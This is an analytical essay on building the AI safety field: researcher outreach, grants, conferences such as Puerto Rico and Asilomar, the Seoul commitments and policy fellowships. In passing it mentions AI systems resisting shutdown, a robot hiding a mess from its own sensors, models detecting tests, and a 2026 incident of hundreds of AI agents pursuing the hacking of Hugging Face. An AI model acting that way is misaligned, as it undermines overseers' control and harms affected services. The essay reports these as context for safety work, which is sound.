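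Academics also need publications and citations, and in 2022 many thought that safety work would bring them neither. This is less of an obstacle now that the leading conferences accept more than a thousand safety papers a year. But a professor with grants, students and a reputation in computer vision still gives up a lot by starting again in another subject. Even people already in the field find it hard to change how they work. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about research on human subjects. They generally thought it valuable, but many lacked the time or money for it, or met resistance from mentors and institutions.

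Hobbhahn found that people took him less seriously if he began with human extinction. He sympathized, because he is sceptical himself when someone says that fertilizer will end civilization and he can't think how it would happen. He did better when he started with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see why a model behaves as it does, and left extinction until someone asked.

Field-builders have tried several approaches, which require very different amounts of commitment from researchers. A private conversation takes less than an hour. Signing a public statement takes a minute, but it links the researcher to a claim that colleagues may find embarrassing. Researchers can take up a new problem from a technical paper without having any opinion about extinction. A grant requires a proposal and then months or years of work, and a residency usually means leaving one's own lab for a while.

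### What a conversation can do

The largest study of private conversations is now mainly of historical interest. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Gates paid them to talk on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes, according to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*. The invitations asked for their views on the future of AI and did not mention safety. Few people replied, and Gates thinks those who did were friendlier than average. They were also not especially senior, since 38 were doctoral students and only 15 were professors of any rank.

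Gates put two arguments to them: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. They were divided on both. At some point in the conversation, 55 people called the first argument valid and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 must have said both.

The common objections were that developers would solve such problems as part of their normal work, that testing would catch them before release, and that nobody would give a system an objective that caused them. Some interviewees pointed out that humans have conflicting goals too. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI, and many assumed that governments or companies had the problem under control.

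Of the 55 interviewees who answered a question about working on alignment, 13 (24%) were potentially interested. That share overstates interest among all the interviewees, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Some of those who declined wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems.

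Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. That is about 14 people for roughly 80 hours of conversation, a very good result for that much time if the new actions were substantial. They may not have been, since reading a paper could count. The study had no comparison group, and people were reporting to the researcher who had interviewed them. ChatGPT can't explain the change, because OpenAI released it after the follow-up.

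Hobbhahn's experience was less encouraging. People who agreed that AI safety was a big problem and knew how they could contribute still rarely changed what they did. He gave up trying to convert them, and now explains why some people work on safety, then suggests a problem close to the listener's own research. Someone who studies neural networks might look at interpretability, for example, and someone who trains agents with rewards might study how to design those rewards.

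Arkose, a nonprofit, tried to do this on a larger scale. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it held one-to-one calls with 311 experienced machine learning professionals. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average and covered the risks, research related to the person's expertise, and specific jobs or grants. Arkose could also introduce callers to any of 41 expert advisors. 114 callers set goals that Arkose would check on later.

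Of the callers who gave feedback straight after the call, 78% said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% of callers gave this feedback, so those who reported acceleration were about 41% of all callers. It is harder to know what callers did later. Arkose surveyed them after six months but, for privacy reasons, did not publish individual successes.

Finding people to call was the laborious part. Only 2.3% of the people Arkose contacted responded. Emails to authors at leading conferences led to 179 of its calls, which at that rate would require nearly 8,000 emails, even if everyone who replied booked a call.

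Arkose closed in 2025 because none of the main funders would support it. They gave little or no explanation, and Arkose guessed that they feared clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off. That fear is reasonable, but it would apply to anyone who approaches senior researchers, and a funder who wants more mentors has to accept some of that risk.

### Papers, readings and a public statement

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is the classic attempt to restate worries about advanced AI as ordinary research. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors published it in 2016, a year after a private meeting in Puerto Rico brought AI researchers together with people worried about AI. They described five problems by imagining a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster, or cover a mess so that it no longer sees it. It might need more human supervision than anyone has time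 to give, try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or apply lessons from an office to a factory where they are dangerous. A machine learning researcher could work on any of these problems without caring about superintelligence.

Nobody seems to have measured how many people changed direction because of the paper. Hobbhahn lists it among the most useful things to send to academics, who tended to take papers more seriously than blog posts, even when the papers hadn't been peer reviewed.

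In 2022 Gates and Collin Burns tested which introductions worked best. Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, asked about 28 randomly selected conference authors to go through eight readings and talks. The authors rated each on a seven-point scale for how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it. The combined ranking was:

1. Jacob Steinhardt's posts on how AI systems change as they grow
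2. Gates's talk on the interviews with researchers
3. Sam Bowman's case for language researchers to take up safety
4. John Schulman's answers to frequent arguments about alignment
5. Stuart Russell's short essay *Of Myths and Moonshine*
6. Paul Christiano's overview of alignment research
7. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard
8. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI

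Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers. The last three entries were popular with effective altruists, so field-builders had probably been handing out the wrong material. Participants commented that they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear, and wanted empirical evidence.

The ranking isn't precise. The top two readings scored 5.7 and 5.4 for how much people liked them, and a reader calculated that a gap that size could easily be chance. Everyone got the readings in the same order with the authors' names attached, so reputation may have counted for as much as content. But having a technical author didn't guarantee a high rank. Steinhardt, Schulman and Christiano all co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and their readings ranked first, fourth and sixth.

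A bigger problem is that the study measured approval and not persuasion. Readers in the discussion of the test noted that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and don't argue that AI could cause extinction. One guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy them and carry on as before. Gates's talk is all about alignment and extinction and still came second, which suggests that researchers will listen to the real worry if it comes with data about their own colleagues. (The participants knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them, though Gates says they seemed happy to be critical.)

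Public statements show researchers what their peers think. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in AI. After researchers of their standing had signed, a young academic could raise the subject with less fear of ridicule. But a one-sentence statement is too short to explain what to work on, and people can agree with it without committing to do anything.

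Later survey results fit that description. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds came from academics and 9% from safety researchers. While 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Without an earlier survey of the same kind, we can't tell how much the statement influenced these views.

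Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas, including instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. More people knew about the alignment problem, with 67% knowing at least a little about it. In 2022, only 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI alignment. The samples differ, and people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond to Field, but awareness has almost certainly risen.

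People who knew AI safety concepts were less likely to dismiss the risk. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field infers that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. It could equally be that worried people seek out the research. The safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms and are worried, also account for some of the pattern.

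Field had participants rate their beliefs before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts: Russell's essay, a 2000 warning about technology by Bill Joy, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid forecast of the near future, or, for comparison, a magazine article on blocking malicious uses of AI. Concern rose slightly, but no text had a significant effect. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It's decent evidence that one short reading doesn't transform anyone's opinion, but it can't rule out the small shifts a field-builder might hope for.

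Field did the work during a summer fellowship, so most of the answers probably date from 2024. Only 27% of respondents then thought existing methods could produce AI that outperforms the best human scientists. That figure is probably higher after two more years of progress, and some researchers who were unpersuaded then may be easier to reach now. Bo and colleagues' 2026 survey can't show whether they are, because it covers people already in AI safety.

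### Grants and the problem of new labels

Grants directly address what researchers say they lack. In a $40 million call that closed in April 2025, Coefficient Giving invited applications from both experts and people who had "barely thought about" the listed topics. It said that many researchers had already switched to safety and done good work. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has used a $12 million grant from the same funder to support academics and independent researchers. According to *Grantmaking*, FAR.AI considers only people nominated by experts, which reduces the work of evaluation but will miss outsiders no expert knows.

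The British government runs a larger scheme, the Alignment Project, with money from other governments, philanthropists and AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60 with a total of £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each. The winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, whom a reading group probably wouldn't have recruited. They will apply the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.

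The scheme may not last long enough to keep such people. The first announcement promised another round in the summer, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A professor who takes on a doctoral student needs several years of funding, and has good reason to keep an older line of research going if the next grant is uncertain.

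Critics worry that grants change what researchers call their work more than what they do. Even without money on offer, Hobbhahn found that many academics were keener to make their topic sound like safety research than to change it, and he admits he did the same. Funders can encourage this. The Alignment Project invited proposals from anyone who saw connections between its questions and their own research, which is a sensible way to attract newcomers but also encourages them to relabel existing work.

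One of the 60 projects shows how hard it is to tell the difference. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will study a training method that Silverstein had already helped to develop. They will test whether a related change makes models learn faster and perform better, which would interest any AI company. They will also test whether the method's predictability can help steer training towards aligned behaviour. That is a real safety question, and perhaps nobody would have asked it without the grant, but only the applicants know what they would have done otherwise.

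Funders can at least ask applicants whether their research would happen without the grant. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a separate fund, with awards of £50,000 to £200,000, for research that would not otherwise happen. Applicants have an obvious incentive to say that theirs wouldn't, so a better check than asking would be to compare the proposal with the applicant's last few papers and to look at what their students work on after the grant ends.

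The usual reply to the critics is that researchers can do useful work without sharing a belief about extinction. Bergemann and Morris can design good incentives for AI agents whatever they think will happen to humanity. This seems right when someone else has stated the problem well. It is less convincing when the researcher has to choose the next problem, because someone who doesn't know what the work is for may pick whatever is easiest to publish. Readers of Gates and Burns's test disagreed about how much this matters, and there is little data to settle the question. A funder could reduce the risk by pairing newcomers with people who know the field. The Alignment Project, for example, offers grantees an expert from the institute's alignment team.

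Residencies go further by bringing senior people into a safety organization. The Anthropic Residency's shortest placements would fit into a sabbatical. The MATS Residency lasts six months to two years and pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, according to cleverhack. It takes up to 30 people a year, lets them pursue their own agendas and requires them to spend at least a third of their time in a MATS office. Few professors who run a lab can leave it for two years, so the longer placements will probably suit people who are between jobs or already planning to leave academia.

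### Mathematicians and consultants

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, September 2026) openly aims to recruit mathematicians. The survey is organized by mathematical field so readers can turn straight to their own, and each section ends with an open problem that requires no background in AI safety.

One section concerns programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, which follows from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Here, S is the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If S has a proof, each program will eventually find it and cooperate, which makes S true. The system can verify that reasoning, so it can prove S. Real programs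 can't search forever, so Levine asks how long the proofs need to be.

Like *Concrete Problems*, this lets people contribute without accepting the larger argument. But Levine makes that argument openly, beginning with a warning that AI threatens to outrun human understanding and control. Levine also has better examples than Gates had in 2022, including an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Some of Gates's interviewees said they would need this sort of evidence from existing systems. It is too early to know how many mathematicians will respond. Those who do may work on elegant problems that turn out not to matter much for real systems, and FairBot is still far removed from the agents companies now sell.

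Consultancies are another place to look, mainly for engineers. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026), which Coefficient Giving funded, identifies 403 consulting firms that offer machine learning services and together have about 3.3 million employees. The researchers used keywords and language models to judge staff résumés, and estimated that the firms employ 1,121 people capable of machine learning research (80% confidence interval 252 to 3,165), or about one in 3,000.

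Even that wide range may be too narrow. In validation, the method wrongly accepted about 7% of unqualified people, which would mean some 240,000 mistakes among 3.3 million employees. The final figure therefore depends heavily on assumptions about how rare the talent is. With the same assumptions, the method counted nine machine learning researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 staff. Schons and colleagues acknowledge that this is implausible and explain that they tuned the method to consultancies.

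Their practical test is more informative. In the summer of 2025, eight firms spent three days extending an existing codebase with a method that makes a model forget selected knowledge. Three firms scored above 90%, two earned a conditional recommendation and three failed. The eight firms charged up to $350 an hour, though two did the trial for free. So some firms can do this work well, but the sample is too small and self-selected to show how common such firms are.

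Even the very good firms preferred to have a senior alignment researcher set the direction, so hiring these firms would increase demand for senior alignment researchers. Hiring them might also be less useful than it was in 2025. The AI agents that Schons and colleagues tried on the same task, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored only 30 to 40%, but models have improved a great deal since then, and well-specified coding tasks are among the things they do best.

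## Using conferences and private meetings

A one-to-one call can interest a researcher in AI safety, but it can't show them that their colleagues are interested too, the way a meeting can. Field-builders also hold meetings to introduce people who might work together, agree on a text, attract money and keep rivals talking to each other. Each purpose needs different guests and rules.

| Purpose | Guests | Format |
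|---|---|---|
| Introduce people | Newcomers, and professionals who could work with them | Large, with plenty of time for one-to-one talks |
| Make a worry respectable | Well-known scientists, including doubters | Private discussion, then a public statement |
| Agree on a text | People who will have to act on it | Drafts in advance, votes on wording, published names |
| Release money | Donors, and researchers who could use the money | A research agenda, with a call for proposals soon afterwards |
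| Keep rivals talking | A few senior people whom each side trusts | Small, private and repeated |

### Introducing people

The first well-known conferences on the subject were the Singularity Summits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, founded them in 2006 with the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The "singularity" was the supposed creation of superintelligence as technology accelerates. *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006) advertised the first summit as a free one-day public event. By 2009, more than 800 people were attending and a weekend ticket cost $498, according to Forbes (2009). Speakers covered anti-ageing science and philosophy as well as AI.

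In December 2012 the institute sold the conference to Singularity University, which teaches business leaders about new technology. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, said in Singularity University's announcement (2012) that the money would help the institute hire mathematicians and computer scientists. The institute had spent seven years building a popular audience before it sold the conference to pay for research. Muehlhauser later noticed that cryonics and nanotechnology had also built a popular audience before turning to research. The summits surely introduced some people to the idea of AI risk, but it is hard to know how many went on to work on it.

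The evidence is better for conferences built around one-to-one meetings. In Bergal's 2023 survey, 12% of respondents named EA Global conferences or their regional versions among their four biggest career influences. Only university groups and 80,000 Hours ranked higher. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal asks for similar large events specifically about AI risk, and for more events like The Curve.

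Most of the newer conferences are for people already working on AI. FAR.AI often holds its Alignment Workshops in the same city and week as a leading machine learning conference, which saves researchers a trip. FAR.AI and three think tanks also held a policy conference in Washington in 2025 for more than 150 technical experts and policymakers, and over 200 people came to the second one in March 2026. A month later, FAR.AI and Redwood held a two-day meeting on AI control, which means preventing harm from AI systems even if they are trying to cause it. About 200 people attended. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and met again in 2026. It publishes proceedings, so academics who attend can get a publication as well as new contacts.

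These attendance figures show demand, but not what the introductions led to. An organizer could easily find out by asking guests a year later whether they had worked with anyone they met.

### Puerto Rico and Elon Musk's $10 million

The meeting with the best-documented results took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organized it. FLI was a nonprofit less than a year old whose founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn. About 80 people came, including AI researchers, economists, lawyers and all three founders of DeepMind.

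The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept the press out of its 2015 conference in Puerto Rico and barred guests from repeating anyone's remarks without permission. It also kept the meeting secret until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*. The programme in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) left more than two hours free after lunch for discussions on the beach. The session on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, came on the second evening, after talks on law, jobs and when human-level AI might arrive. Hobbhahn later found that academics responded better to the same order.

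After the meeting, FLI published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, with a list of research priorities. Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Daniel Dewey wrote the first draft, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, and more than 5,000 people eventually signed the letter. Conn (2015) recalled in *2015*, an account for FLI, that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the meeting, but essentially everyone there had signed by the end.

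The meeting probably converted fewer people than Conn's account suggests. The organizing committee already included Russell, DeepMind's founders and two computer scientists who had led an earlier panel on the long-term future of AI. But the letter made their concern visible to researchers who had not attended.

Elon Musk, a guest at the meeting, gave FLI $10 million for research within two weeks. According to Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he said that leading AI researchers were calling safety important and that he agreed. Musk was already an adviser to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER 2015), so he might have given money to the cause anyway. But the meeting gave him a research agenda to fund and well-known scientists to vouch for it, so he probably gave sooner, and perhaps more, than he would have otherwise.

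FLI then invited proposals, received nearly 300 and funded 37 projects with about $7 million. Open Philanthropy supplied $1.186 million of this after reading the proposals and concluding that Musk's money would not cover all the good ones. It thought that some of the 37 projects would probably have found funding elsewhere, but doubted that most would have. The grants therefore probably paid for much research that would not otherwise have happened, although this estimate relies on Open Philanthropy's judgment of a programme it had helped to fund.

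The grant competition was rushed, which reduced its benefit. Reviewers advised finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some applicants wondered whether such small grants were worth the paperwork. Several applicants from leading institutions with strong proposals dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly why the winners included too little work on deep learning, the technique behind nearly all the progress since. A donor who is ready to give after a meeting can usually wait a month while someone who knows the academic field checks the application rules.

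(Two of the guests, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, helped found OpenAI before the end of the year.)

### Twenty-three principles at Asilomar

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held another private conference, this time to produce a joint text. It took place at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organizers collected existing opinions on managing AI, condensed them into a list and surveyed the guests before they arrived. At the meeting, small groups revised the list, sometimes producing several versions of one principle, and then everyone voted. FLI kept the 23 principles that at least 90% supported.

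The 90% rule prevented a few organizers from passing off their own opinions as a consensus. It also favoured wording that required little of anyone. For example, one principle is that designers of highly autonomous systems should make sure the systems' goals align with human values. Almost nobody objects to this, although in 2017 no one knew how to do it.

People could also sign without sharing the worry behind the text. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed, agreed with the principle that researchers should avoid strong assumptions about the limits of future AI. But he thought it implied that superhuman AI was coming soon, which bothered him because he considered job losses and terrorists using AI more pressing.

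The easiest result to trace is the California legislature's endorsement of the Asilomar AI Principles in August 2018. By then, more than 3,800 researchers and other experts had signed the principles, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). But the endorsement was a resolution rather than a law, so it did not require companies to do anything.

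The 1975 meeting had far more practical force. Greenfieldboyce's *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits* (2025) recounts that about 150 scientists attended, with a few lawyers and journalists, after researchers had voluntarily stopped the experiments in question. The scientists were setting rules for their own laboratories, and the following year the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the researchers it funded. The AI researchers of 2017 had not stopped any work, and no major funder was ready to enforce what they agreed. People in AI safety knew the comparison needed care. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a study by Katja Grace of whether the usual story, that scientists headed off a danger in 1975, was true.

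The Asilomar name is still popular. In April 2026 more than 100 experts met there to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out the results. The conference secretariat adopted the principles itself, based on the discussions. This is quicker than seeking near-unanimity, but the experts can disown any principle they dislike.

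### Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West. IDAIS lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Guests have included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Participants in Beijing recommended limits that AI developers should never cross, and those in Venice asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* called the Venice statement the group's most substantive consensus so far, though Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, hosted the meeting.

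These statements have not clearly led to any government decision, and the scientists cannot commit their governments to anything. But they can get to know one another well enough to work together later. Bengio, Yao and another IDAIS participant, Zhang Ya-Qin, now sit on the steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities that has attracted a much larger group. They might have joined it without IDAIS, but several years of meetings may have helped.

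Singapore's government convened the first meeting for the *Singapore Consensus* in April 2025 and the second on 18–19 May 2026. The latest edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), came out in July with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance.

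Rivals can agree on such a text because it sticks to research priorities and avoids policy. Casper and Mindermann argue that companies and countries can share much of this research without losing much competitive advantage. The research includes safety tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a public model so that nobody can easily restore it by retraining. A funder could turn either into a call for proposals, which would be difficult with most of the 2017 principles.

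The 2026 edition also covers how society can withstand failures and misuse, because recent incidents showed that prevention isn't enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving them no more access than they need. But nobody has promised to pay for the research or follow the principles, and the contributors speak only for themselves. They also concede that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, so agreeing on research won't be enough without better incentives to use it.

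### Did the Seoul signatories keep their promise?

Britain hosted the first government summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China were among the 28 countries that signed its declaration. The summit's clearest lasting result is a regular scientific report, which the countries there commissioned. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, and 29 countries nominated advisers. According to *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), the United States commented on drafts but declined to endorse the final version, and Bengio called that decision largely symbolic.

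South Korea and Britain held the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025, and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China did not sign the Seoul declaration but did sign the Paris one.

The companies' promises at Seoul are the easiest to check. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later. Each agreed to publish a framework by the Paris summit on 10–11 February 2025, saying which risks from its models would be intolerable and what it would do about them. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those limits, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

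METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of the twenty as having published a framework by December 2025. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The March 2025 version of the list has the same eight names, so METR saw none of them catch up over the next nine months.

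Twelve out of twenty also overstates what the summit achieved, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, which were the model for the Seoul text. Of the other 17 companies, nine produced one. Some of the nine might have done so eventually without the summit, but the timing suggests that the promise and its deadline mattered. More than half of the twelve frameworks date from 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and some came out in the week of the Paris summit.

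In Seoul, the signatories promised to publish a framework and also to halt deployment and development under certain conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published policies and finds conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Only six contain both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. So at the end of 2025, fewer than a third of the signatories had a published policy that covered both deployment and development.

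The frameworks also leave companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The standard is demanding for such a young practice, but a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%. Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" serious steps such as a pause, so an outsider can't tell whether it has broken a commitment. There have also been few outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

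California has since required large developers to have such frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The Seoul summit may have had more effect through this law than through companies' willingness to keep their promises, because it is easier to require something of a whole industry when most of its leading companies have already agreed to do it. Legislators might still have copied Anthropic's policy without the summit.

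### Who gets invited

Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* describes the institute's conferences as "invite-only". The usual defence is that people speak more freely in a small private group, particularly if they work for competing companies. That justifies keeping journalists out, but it doesn't explain who gets invited. At the Puerto Rico conference, the session on jobs featured economists and other academics, a McKinsey consultant and an AI entrepreneur, but a trade unionist could have kept the discussion confidential just as well.

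Shobita Parthasarathy argued in *Science* that the 1975 Asilomar meeting may have made scientists less able to consider public concerns around the world, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025). If so, AI researchers who copied the meeting's format may also have become less able to consider those concerns.

Some people who felt left out have organized their own events. When Britain held its summit in 2023, Mozilla and Columbia University published a letter arguing that open AI models are good for safety, and more than 1,800 people signed it. In November 2024 the two institutions gathered over 45 experts in San Francisco to write a research agenda. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports that the communities AI harms most have too few ways to take part in making it safe. The San Francisco meeting was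 also mostly for experts, which suggests that wanting broader participation is not enough to bring it about. To include these communities, an organizer would have to pay for travel and preparation, and reserve places before well-known people fill them.

The complaint that safety meetings ignore present harms is weaker than it used to be. Even the Puerto Rico meeting had sessions on jobs and the law. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* covers sexual abuse imagery and harm to users' mental health, and its contributors include Rumman Chowdhury, best known for work on bias and accountability in AI. But a wider range of guests makes it harder to agree on anything specific. Casper and Mindermann deal with this by giving each problem its own list of research priorities, so nobody has to agree on which problem matters most.

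Meetings can also give companies prestige they haven't earned. The Seoul signatories got good publicity in May 2024 for frameworks that weren't due for nine months, and eight of them still hadn't delivered a year and a half later. Excluding companies wouldn't help, because only they can carry out most of the commitments made at these meetings. But hosts can choose when to give companies credit. The Paris organizers could have reserved the stage for companies that had published a framework and read out the names of those that hadn't.

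## Building a supply of people for AI policy

Governments need staff who understand AI to turn summit promises into law and check whether companies keep them, but such staff are scarce. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reported in October that no member of the US House of Representatives seemed to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican who has introduced a bill requiring AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, was about to hire the first. In other offices, an aide covers AI along with other subjects.

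### How policy jobs differ from research jobs

A research organization with money can create a post for a good applicant, but Congress has a fixed number of offices with limited budgets. Members' aides get much of their technical knowledge from committee staff. According to Irwin, the majority party hires most of those staff, so an election can replace many of the experts at once. A recruit therefore has to suit a party as well as a job, and working for one party can make it harder to work for the other later.

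Political experience also matters more. An aide has to know who must agree to a bill and when it is too late to amend it, and people mostly learn this by working in government. Many national security jobs also require a clearance, which the United States generally grants only to its own citizens, after checks that can take months.

A placement programme can easily show where its fellows went, but not what they achieved there. While researchers publish under their own names, an aide's work appears under a senator's name or stays private. For example, there may be no public record that an aide talked a senator out of a bad clause.

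### The main routes

| Programme | What fellows do | Length | Who pays them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Research in Britain or Washington | About 3 months | GovAI |
| IAPS | Policy research with a mentor | About 3 months | IAPS |
| Talos | Training, often followed by work at a European think tank | Several months | Talos, during placements |
| TechCongress | Work in a congressional office or committee | Up to a year | TechCongress |
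| Horizon | Work in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank | 6 or 12 months, sometimes renewed | Horizon |

GovAI, a research organization that began in Oxford, gives each fellow a supervisor and a project. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents 36 fellows, and its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents 16 more. An earlier Washington group took part in autumn 2025 (*DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*, 2026). Some fellows extend their previous work, while others try a completely new subject. The reports describe the fellows' projects and don't include how many fellows went on to work in government.

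The thousands of applications that IAPS received for one round of its fellowship suggest that plenty of people are interested in policy work. Some of them would have lacked the citizenship required for sensitive government jobs, and others would have had no political experience. Talos faces a different obstacle in Europe. EU institutions mostly recruit through their own competitions and contracts, so a think tank placement brings fellows close to officials but doesn't make them officials.

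TechCongress places technologists in Congress as fellows. Its *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026, of whom eight work for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for the House Appropriations Committee. Nine work at least partly on AI, and the rest on subjects such as privacy, energy and export controls. TechCongress has placed 123 fellows so far, 30 of whom became full-time congressional staff, according to its *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*.

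Horizon, founded in 2022, is the placement programme with the closest ties to AI safety funders. It says that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs. This figure isn't directly comparable with TechCongress's 24%, which counts only jobs in Congress. Horizon's applicants also wanted such careers before they applied. In its charity evaluation *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Founders Pledge concluded that it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence, although every fellow its researchers interviewed said that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service.

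### From an application to a Senate office

An engineer who wants to work on AI for a US senator can seek a fellowship from Horizon. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for its 2027 fellows. Candidates had to apply by 30 August 2026, then complete written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid test. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.

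A funder could probably have the most influence through the selection of fellows. If it wanted people with particular beliefs in Congress, it could press for a selection process that favoured them, and the congressional rules on fellows don't cover how an outside programme chooses its candidates.

From January to March, the engineer takes a part-time online course on how the federal government works and how to write memos, then spends a weekend in Washington meeting dozens of policy experts. Whoever chooses the readings and guests can affect which opinions a newcomer considers normal.

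In April and May the engineer chooses which offices to approach, and Horizon helps with introductions and interview practice. Horizon could favour some offices by introducing fellows to them more warmly, but the senator's office decides whether to make an offer. Most fellows receive several offers.

The engineer starts work in the summer, about ten months after applying. Horizon pays a base salary of $130,000 and a further $17,000 in place of benefits, while the office directs all the work. From here on, Senate rules apply:

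- A fellow who works full time for more than 90 days must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct, according to the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*.
- The office must file a report on the fellow's outside pay at the start, every quarter and at the end, as the Senate Ethics Committee (2021) explains. Fellows above a salary threshold must also disclose their own finances. The threshold was $132,552 in 2021, so a senior fellow on $190,000 would have to do this, but the engineer might not.
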